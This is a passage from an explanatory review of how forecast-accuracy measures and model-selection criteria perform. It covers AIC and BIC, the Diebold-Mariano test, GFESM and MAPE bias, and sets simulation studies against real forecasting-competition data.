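If β stayed at 0.3, BIC would be right practically every time from n = 1,000 onward.

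The calculation assumes a coefficient that shrinks as the sample grows, which real coefficients don't do. It is still useful because some effects are barely detectable at any sample size, and BIC misses more of them than AIC does. Leaving out the predictor adds β² = 9/n to the expected squared error, while estimating its coefficient adds only 1/n, though both amounts are negligible at n = 1,000,000.

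The guarantees in the last two rows of the earlier table can also need a long series before they help. With α = 0.5 and n = 100, an early shock in the mildly explosive series grows about 14,000-fold, which is easy to see. With α = 0.1, it grows only about fivefold at n = 100 and sevenfold at n = 1,000. Tao and Yu report that their simulations agree with the theory. They also plot a random walk beside a near-unit-root series built from the same shocks, and the two are very hard to tell apart even after 1,000 observations.

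### Finding the true order or forecasting well

The usual advice is to use BIC to find the true model and AIC to forecast. This is because a longer autoregression approximates the series better but has more coefficients to estimate. If the true order is finite, terms beyond it don't improve the approximation, and BIC's heavier penalty keeps them out. If the true order is infinite, every extra term improves the approximation a little, and BIC selects too few.

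Ing measured both effects with simulated series of the form

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + εₜ₊₁ + θεₜ,

where ε is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If θ = 0, an autoregression of order 1 is true. Otherwise no finite autoregression is true, although long ones come close. The criteria chose among orders from 1 up to √n, with 5,000 replications per setting.

The table gives the ratio of AIC's excess forecast error to the other rule's, where "excess" means the squared error beyond the unavoidable noise. A ratio above 1 means the other rule forecasts better than AIC.

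| φ, θ | BIC, n = 180 | BIC, n = 1,000 | Two-stage rule, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 2.65 |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0, 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

In the first row, BIC is also better at recovering the true order. By a large-sample calculation, BIC picks the true order about 97% of the time at n = 180 and 99% at n = 1,000. AIC picks it about 71% of the time however long the series is, because many longer autoregressions can score better than the true one by chance. A recovery trial could not score the other rows, because none of their candidates is the true model.

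The conflict is partly about what the researcher assumes. When the true model is a finite autoregression, BIC does better at both tasks. The case for AIC rests on the view that real series seldom have a short, exact model.

BIC's disadvantage in the last row affects forecast error more than its advantage in the first, although the ratios make the advantage look larger. At n = 1,000, estimating the one coefficient of the true autoregression adds about 0.1% to the squared error. AIC's excess is four times that, which adds only about 0.3% more. In the last row, even the best order adds nearly 5%, so BIC's ratio of 0.66 means an extra loss of about 2.4%. In this experiment, AIC is safer than BIC for a forecaster who doesn't know which row applies.

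Ing designed the two-stage rule to combine both advantages. It applies a criterion like BIC to the first part of the series, about 117 of the 1,000 observations in the version shown, and then to the whole series. If the two selected orders agree, a finite true order is plausible and the rule keeps the selected order. If the order has grown with the sample, the rule uses AIC instead. It gives up some of BIC's gain in the first row and avoids nearly all of the loss in the last row.

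### Exact recovery as a score in 2026

Researchers still use exact recovery to compare methods. Makieła (2026), in *Model Uncertainty under Non-Gaussian Errors*, did so for stochastic frontier models, which economists use to measure how far firms fall short of their best possible output. The error in such a model combines ordinary noise with an inefficiency that can only reduce output. Makieła tested whether modelling this lopsided error, rather than assuming a normal one, helps to find the right explanatory variables.

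The trial had 27 scenarios, with 100 simulated data sets per scenario and 500 observations per data set. Four variables belonged in the model and 4, 8 or 10 did not. A method scored 1 if its best model contained those four variables and no others, and 0 otherwise.

Modelling the lopsided error raised exact recovery by an average of 9.3 percentage points. Three scenarios, with gains of 53, 60 and 64 points, account for about 70% of the total gain. In those three, inefficiency was large relative to the noise and the variables explained little of the output. In 17 of the 27 scenarios, the two methods were within two points of each other, which is weak evidence of any difference with only 100 data sets.

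In the scenario where exact recovery rose by 64 points, Makieła also reports that the share of relevant variables the method found rose by only 17.5 points, or 0.7 of a variable out of four. Exact recovery makes the gain look much larger because it counts missing one variable the same as missing all four.

This study uses BIC only as a filter, so BIC doesn't have to rank the true model first to be useful. With 14 candidate variables there are 16,384 possible models, and the full calculation is slow for each one, so Makieła ranked them by the BIC of the simpler normal-error version. In every scenario tested, the top 100 held on average at least 98% of the total posterior probability (the probability that a model is true, given the data and the prior assumptions).

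### The Diebold-Mariano test

AIC and BIC always name a winner, however small the lead. The test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995 asks whether the lead could be luck. Let dᵢ be the first model's loss on forecast i minus the second model's, where the loss can be a squared error, an absolute error or another measure. The statistic is

DM = (average of the dᵢ) / (standard error of that average).

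If the two models are equally accurate and certain conditions hold, DM is approximately standard normal in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In a recovery trial, a significance test adds a third outcome, "no significant difference", which is the most common result when the rival models are close. In the 2003 study, SD picked the true curve over the steeper rival about 74% of the time. By the same normal approximation, a test on squared errors would significantly favour the true curve in about 9% of samples and the rival in less than 1%. In the other 90% or so, the choice would depend on which model the researcher had made the default.

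A significance test can't correct an accuracy measure that targets the wrong quantity. In that study, the flatter curve is the false model, yet its MAPE is lower than the true model's by almost three standard deviations. A Diebold-Mariano test on percentage errors would show the false model to be significantly better in roughly four samples out of five.

Some measures don't suit the test at all, because it needs losses with a finite mean and variance. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, checked this with outcomes generated as

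y = 5x₁ + 5x₂ + noise.

One model used only x₁ and the other only x₂, so both were false and, by symmetry, equally accurate. Franses made 1,000 one-step forecasts with each model, calculated the test statistic, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of two generators. With squared, absolute and scaled absolute errors, the statistic followed a normal distribution. With percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to a random walk forecast, its distribution was far from normal and differed between generators.

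Franses concludes that this supports MASE. It supports MAE just as much, because MASE's constant divisor cancels out of the test statistic.

The percentage measures fail partly because both generators centre the outcomes on zero, where percentage errors become very large. Lognormal outcomes like those in the software trials have percentage errors with a finite mean and variance, so the test can work there, although it will still favour low forecasts. The version of sMAPE that Franses used divides by |y + f|, which can be close to zero when the forecast and the outcome have opposite signs. The version that divides by |y| + |f| doesn't have this problem, because no error can exceed 200%.

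### Switching only after a significant test

Many forecasters stay with the simple model unless the test shows that the complex one has been significantly more accurate on past data. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, tested whether this rule improves forecasts.

Costantini and Kunst had two models forecast the second half of each simulated series one step at a time, then compared two strategies for choosing which model would forecast the next value. The plain strategy used the model with the lower MSE. The gated strategy used the simpler model unless the more complex one had a significantly lower MSE at the 5% level. They scored each strategy by the squared error of that final forecast, not by whether it chose the true model. Most results come from 1,000 replications.

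In the main design, the simple model was an autoregression of order 1. The data came from the complex model, ARMA(1,1), which adds a moving-average term that uses the previous forecast error. With 50 observations, a gate with simulated critical values helped when the moving-average term was close to zero but did harm when it was large. With 100 observations, the plain strategy was better for most parameter values. AIC did about as well as the gate with simulated critical values and takes far less computing.

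The gate with ordinary normal critical values did considerably worse, because the normal approximation isn't valid when one model is a special case of the other. It kept the simple model even when the moving-average term was sizeable.

The other designs compared different pairs of autoregressions and ARMA models. The table gives the average squared error in four cases, with ordinary critical values for the significance test.

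| Generator and sample size | Always autoregression | Always ARMA | Lower MSE | Lower MSE and significant | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1), n = 200 | 1.164 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 1.040 | 0.982 |
| Autoregression of order 2, n = 100 | 1.002 | 1.158 | 1.014 | 1.004 | 1.010 |
| US output growth, n = 100 (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.115 | 1.133 | 1.113 | 1.112 | 1.131 |
| UK inflation, n = 200 | 0.183 | 0.206 | 0.191 | 0.183 | 0.190 |

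In the first row, where the ARMA model is true, the gate loses about a third of the possible gain from using that model. In the second and fourth rows, the autoregression is the better model, and the gate helps by keeping it. The gate works well when the default is already the right choice, but a forecaster with real data can't know in advance whether it is.

The US generator is a threshold autoregression, whose equation changes with recent growth, so neither model is true. The plain strategy chose ARMA in 303 of 1,000 samples. Adding the gate cut this to 58 but barely changed accuracy. When the two strategies gave different forecasts, the wins were divided 123 to 122. With 200 observations the plain strategy led 118 to 106, but McNemar's statistic for that lead is only 0.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

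Costantini and Kunst conclude that adding a significance test doesn't systematically improve forecasts. They overstate the case at one point in their summary, where they say that the test made the inflation forecasts worse in every variant. In their own figures, the test lowered the error from 0.191 to 0.183 at n = 200 and from 0.183 to 0.181 at n = 100.

The 5% level is a doubtful choice here because it suits settings where wrongly abandoning the default is much worse than wrongly keeping it. For a forecaster, both mistakes reduce accuracy, and the plain comparison already behaves like a test at a level of about 15% to 20%. A stricter test makes sense if the complex model is expensive to run or if there is independent reason to trust the simple one.

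## Whether simulated results carry over to real forecasting

Both software trials took their curves and noise levels from real projects, but a formula with one predictor and one random factor is much simpler than whatever determines how long a project takes. Forecasters have argued since the early 1990s about whether such simulations are a good basis for choosing an accuracy measure.

### The dispute over GFESM

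An economist can forecast output for the next two quarters as levels or as quarterly changes. Each version can be calculated from the other, but MSE may favour one model on the levels and another on the changes. Clements and Hendry (1993) criticised MSE for this in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors* and proposed a replacement, the generalized forecast error second moment (GFESM).

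If e₁ and e₂ are the errors one and two quarters ahead,

GFESM = E[e₁²] × E[e₂²] − (E[e₁e₂])².

With more variables or horizons, GFESM is the determinant of a larger matrix, which holds the average product of every pair of errors.

Two invented models show the difference between scoring forecasts of levels and forecasts of changes. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the forecast levels for the first and second quarters, so the error in the forecast change for the second quarter is e₂ − e₁. Both models have E[e₁²] = 1. Model A has E[e₂²] = 2 and E[e₁e₂] = 1, while model B has E[e₂²] = 1.5 and E[e₁e₂] = 0.25. The mean squared error of the forecast change is therefore 1 for model A and 2 for model B, so model A forecasts the change more accurately even though model B forecasts the second-quarter level more accurately.

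| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two MSEs, levels | 3 | 2.5 | B |
| Sum of the two MSEs, changes | 2 | 3 | A |
| GFESM, levels | 1 | 1.44 | A |
| GFESM, changes | 1 | 1.44 | A |

Clements and Hendry illustrated their case with a simulation. In *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Fildes (1995) objected that the simulation had no obvious relationship to real data, that Clements and Hendry had ignored other important criteria for a measure, and that earlier empirical studies had already shown that MSE was a poor basis for comparisons.

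The property in the table follows from algebra and holds for any pair of models, so the objection to the simulation doesn't affect it. The objection matters more for how well GFESM ranks models in samples of ordinary size. The objection to MSE is partly about units, and that part largely doesn't apply to GFESM. Measuring a variable in thousands multiplies every model's GFESM by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. But GFESM still uses squared errors, so a few extreme outcomes can dominate it.

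Other critics, including the economist Robert Engle, complained that GFESM gives too much weight to errors one step ahead. When a model is correct and its coefficients are known, those errors alone determine the ranking at every horizon. *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations* (Hendry and Martinez, 2016) summarises the defence by Clements, Hendry and others, who argued that this property disappears once forecasters have to estimate the coefficients or the error variance changes. They added that the ordinary sum of MSEs has the same property when everything is known. This defence also relies on real forecasting differing from the simplest theoretical case.

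GFESM has a more serious practical problem. With K variables and H horizons, the estimate is exactly zero whenever the forecaster has fewer than K × H sets of past errors, so every model gets the same perfect score. In a simulation by Hendry and Martinez with two variables, four horizons and six observations, the true GFESM averaged 1.21 and the standard estimate was 0. The same thing certainly happens with real data, because it doesn't depend on how the data were generated. Of the 17 earlier applications they list, one had ten observations for a matrix with ten rows, the minimum needed to avoid a zero estimate. Two others had far too few observations and avoided the problem by assuming that errors in different variables were unrelated.

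Hendry and Martinez propose a better estimator, but it is hard to choose how much of the sample its first step should use. In the same simulation, its estimates averaged 1.09, 0.35 or 0.02, depending on that choice.

### Judging measures without a true model

The empirical studies that Armstrong and Fildes had in mind include *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992). It compared six measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition, a 1982 contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 real series. Three of the measures use the relative absolute error (RAE), which is a method's absolute error divided by the absolute error of a no-change forecast. If the outcome is 115, the method's forecast is 120 and the no-change forecast is 105, the RAE is 5/10 = 0.5.

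The six measures were

- RMSE, the square root of the mean squared error
- MAPE
- MdAPE, the median absolute percentage error
- GMRAE, the geometric mean of the RAEs
- MdRAE, the median of the RAEs
- Percent Better, the share of series on which a method beats the no-change forecast.

The reliability test split the annual series into five groups of 18 and the quarterly series into five groups of about 20. In each group, the forecasting methods were ranked by each accuracy measure, with 11 methods for the annual data and 13 for the quarterly data. Agreement between the rankings from different groups was measured by a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

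A second test, shown in the last column below, compares each measure's ranking on the full sample with the consensus, which is the average of all six measures' rankings.

| Measure | Quarterly, 1 ahead | Quarterly, 8 ahead | Annual, 1 ahead | Annual, 6 ahead | Average reliability | Agreement with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| MdAPE | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
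| MAPE | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| GMRAE | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| MdRAE | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Percent Better | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

RMSE is clearly the least reliable accuracy measure. Armstrong and Collopy calculated that it would need 170 annual series to be as reliable as Percent Better is with 18, and that MAPE would need 49. But they put the number of series into a formula that needs the number of methods ranked, so these figures don't follow from their data. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard way to estimate how reliability grows with sample size, gives roughly 230 series for RMSE and 85 for MAPE, so their conclusion about RMSE still holds.

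These tests use agreement as the standard in place of a true model. A measure does well if it ranks the methods the same way on different series, or the same way as other measures. Armstrong and Collopy also ran a test that treated the MdAPE ranking on all 90 annual series as "truth". For forecasts one year ahead, GMRAE's rankings on groups of 18 series had an average correlation of 0.88 with that ranking. The corresponding figure for forecasts one quarter ahead was only 0.46.

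Measuring agreement does not reveal a consistent bias. Against the flatter curve in the 2003 software study, MAPE should pick the false model in at least 998 of 1,000 samples, which would make it almost perfectly reliable despite a recovery rate near zero. In the table, MAPE agrees best with the consensus, although Armstrong and Collopy themselves say that it favours low forecasts. The consensus is also a doubtful standard because each measure contributes a sixth of it, and a measure with a different purpose will agree with it less. Dennis Ahlburg, who commented on the article when it appeared, would have given the consensus less weight for that reason.

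The measures agreed more when there was more data. The average correlation between their one-year-ahead rankings was 0.34 on 18 annual series and 0.68 on all 90. Much of the disagreement on small samples was therefore probably noise, but the disagreement that remained on all 90 series could reflect real differences in how the measures score forecasts.

Armstrong and Collopy also used their own judgment to rate the measures on sensitivity (whether a small improvement in a model changes the score) and protection against outliers.

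| Measure | Sensitivity | Protection against outliers |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | good | poor |
| MAPE | good | poor |
| GMRAE | good | fair |
| MdAPE | poor | good |
| MdRAE | poor | good |
| Percent Better | poor | good |

Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recommended GMRAE for tuning a model, MdRAE for choosing between methods when there are few series, and MdAPE when there are many. They advised against using RMSE to compare methods across series. Chris Chatfield had found that five of the 1,001 series in the M-competition dominated the RMSE rankings.

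This is consistent with the good results for MSE in some of the recovery trials, which scored every model on one data set in one unit. Armstrong and Collopy averaged over series of very different sizes, and they say that their conclusions may not apply to a single series. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, favors MSE and symmetric MAPE for reporting the results of a specific method.

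Relative measures also have a weakness, since the RAE is infinite when the no-change forecast is exactly right and the method's forecast isn't. In the data Armstrong and Collopy used, 2% to 4% of single-horizon RAEs were below 0.01 or above 10, and they replaced these values with the nearer limit. Hyndman and Koehler later proposed MASE to avoid this problem.

### Real series are also a sample

Using real data doesn't settle how far a result generalises. Patrick Thompson, another commentator on the 1992 article, objected that nobody had drawn the M-competition series at random from a larger population, so formal conclusions apply only to those series. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*, replied that there would be little reason to do such research if nobody could generalise from it. They added that their conclusions from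 the M-competition had held up on four other data sets, though those conclusions were about forecasting methods rather than error measures. They invited others to repeat the study of measures on new data.

Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy questioned the search for a best method or a true model. They found it hard to imagine a true model of how the economy will move over the next six months. If they are right, the rate at which a measure picks the true model in a simulation has no equivalent in real economic forecasting. That rate could still show whether the measure is biased toward high or low forecasts, because the bias depends on the distribution of the outcomes, not on whether a simple formula produced them.

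Winkler and Murphy recommended studying how forecasts and outcomes vary together, using several measures that each covered a different aspect. Armstrong and Collopy doubted that this would improve decisions. Their own work on forecasting rules had already produced several thousand summary statistics, and they worried that people with more measures to choose from would pick the ones that confirmed their beliefs.

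### Synthetic series that show one fault

Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, used artificial data in a different way. They built three small examples, each meant to expose one fault in a measure, and made no attempt to represent real series. They wanted to test a new measure, UMBRAE. For each forecast, it divides the absolute error by the sum of that error and a benchmark's error, which gives a number between 0 and 1. If B is the average of these numbers,

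UMBRAE = B / (1 − B).

A score below 1 means the method beat the benchmark, usually the no-change forecast. A single huge error has limited influence because it can add at most 1 to the sum used to calculate B.

The first example tests resistance to outliers. It compares a forecast that is about 10% off on ten outcomes with three copies that each contain one large error. The worst copy's RMSE was about 36 times the original's, and its MAE was about 15 times the original's. sMAPE, GMRAE and UMBRAE changed much less. RMSE's sensitivity to outliers may or may not be a fault, depending on the use, since one very large error can matter more to an electricity supplier than many small ones.

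The second example compares forecasts 10% above every outcome with forecasts 10% below. Only sMAPE scored the two sets differently, and its formula gives 9.5% for the high forecasts and 10.5% for the low ones. sMAPE therefore fails this symmetry test, which MAPE passes. Yet in Tofallis's trial with constant forecasts at σ = 0.4, choosing by sMAPE identified the true model far more often than choosing by MAPE.

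The results differ because Chen and colleagues vary the forecast around a fixed outcome, while a recovery trial varies the outcome around a fixed forecast. Outcomes of 8 and 12.5 are equally far from a forecast of 10 on the log scale, and sMAPE penalises them equally, while MAPE penalises the 8 more. For choosing a model under multiplicative noise, the relevant symmetry is this one, between outcomes around a fixed forecast.

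In the third example the outcomes are Fibonacci numbers from 2 to 144. One forecast is 20% too high throughout. The other has the same absolute errors in reverse order, so its error is 28.8 when the outcome is 2 and 0.4 when it is 144. The two forecasts have the same MAE, RMSE, MASE and GMRAE, but MAPE is 20% for the first and, by direct calculation, 239% for the second. The ties are correct if every unit of error does equal harm, though Chen and colleagues treat them as a weakness.

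In these examples, the standard is the researcher's view of how a good measure should behave, rather than a true model. The examples contain no repeated random noise, so they are easy to check and need no replications, but they can't show how often a fault in a measure would lead someone to choose the wrong model.

### How much real rankings change

Chen and colleagues also applied nine measures to real data from the M3-competition, a later contest with 3,003 series. They ranked 22 methods and the no-change forecast by their accuracy one to six periods ahead, then repeated the ranking with 3% trimming to reduce the influence of extreme errors. The nine measures included MRAE, the ordinary mean of the RAEs, and AvgRelMAE, a geometric average across series of the method's MAE divided by the benchmark's.

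The table gives each measure's average rank correlation with the other eight and the Theta method's rank under that measure. Theta, a statistical method, came first under most of the measures.

| Measure | Correlation, all errors | Correlation, trimmed | Theta's rank, all errors | Theta's rank, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.56 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| RMSE | 0.10 | 0.75 | 11 | 2 |
| MASE | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |
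| AvgRelMAE | 0.52 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| MRAE | 0.14 | 0.19 | 5 | 8 |
| GMRAE | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |
| MAPE | 0.54 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| sMAPE | 0.58 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| UMBRAE | 0.52 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |

RMSE differed from the other measures mainly because of a few extreme errors. After trimming, its correlation with MAE rose from 0.65 to 0.95. MRAE, however, ranked the no-change forecast first both before and after trimming, while most other measures ranked it last. The no-change forecast always has an MRAE of exactly 1, and every other method gets very large ratios wherever the no-change forecast was nearly right.

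*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures (2021)* found only small discrepancies between measures in a large empirical study, especially between measures in the same category (percentage, relative or scaled). It focuses on the average ranks of the forecasting methods, which limits the influence of extreme errors much as trimming does.

Differences between the forecasts being compared can explain why these results seem to conflict with the simulations, in which the choice of measure could reverse the winner in almost every sample. The curves in the software trials differed mainly in how high they forecast, which is where the measures' targets matter most. Methods in a competition also differ in how erratic they are, and all sensible measures penalise erratic forecasts. If a method forecasts too high on some series and too low on others, much of its bias can also cancel out over 3,003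 series, but not when a firm is choosing a model for one product.

The generators in these trials also never change, while real processes often do. *On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria (2023)*, which uses series from the later M4 competition, found that simple error measures computed on the fitting data can select models effectively, especially when they focus on the most recent observations. In a trial with a fixed true model, there is no reason to prefer recent observations, because the old ones are just as informative.

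### Which simulated findings appear in real data

MAPE's bias toward low forecasts has the best support, and checking it doesn't require a true model. A forecast of zero always has a MAPE of 100%. On the real software projects that Belady and Lehman collected, least squares had an MMRE of 142%, so forecasting zero hours for every project would have scored better.

How strongly MAPE favours low forecasts depends on the noise, which varies between real data sets. The fitted σ was 0.6 for the Desharnais projects and 0.79 for the Finnish ones. If the errors are lognormal, the forecast that minimises MAPE is 30% below the median for the Desharnais projects and 46% below it for the Finnish ones. At the Finnish noise level, even a model that gives the exact mean effort has an expected MAPE of 112%, again worse than the 100% from forecasting zero.

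The M3 series are much less noisy on average. The methods' MAPEs were between 15% and 19%, about what a true model would get at σ = 0.2, where the forecast that minimizes MAPE is only 4% below the median. MAPE's preference for low forecasts probably didn't affect the M3 rankings much, because MAPE had a correlation of 0.84 with sMAPE, which doesn't share that preference, and 0.95 after trimming. The simulated failures of MAPE at σ = 0.4 and above are therefore realistic for software projects, but they would exaggerate the problem for a typical M3 series.

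A firm can test the MAPE on its own data by multiplying all its forecasts by 0.9 and recalculating. If the original forecasts add up to the actual total and the MAPE still falls, the measure favors forecasts that are too low for budgeting.

The evidence that the squared log ratio outperforms sMAPE is much weaker. Tofallis found that it did so in simulations with normally distributed log errors. If the log errors instead followed a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, and the noise was low, sMAPE would need only about half as many outcomes as the squared log ratio to estimate the distribution's centre equally well.

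The M3 errors don't look like draws from a single lognormal distribution. Trimming lowered the Theta method's MAPE by 29%, from 14.9% to 10.5%, but the reduction would have been less than 10% if the errors had been lognormal with the same average size. This could be because the errors within each series have fat tails, which would favour sMAPE, or because some series are much noisier than others. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the errors of individual series, and the answer could differ between kinds of data.

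The recovery rates themselves have no direct support from real data, and no competition could provide it without a known true model.
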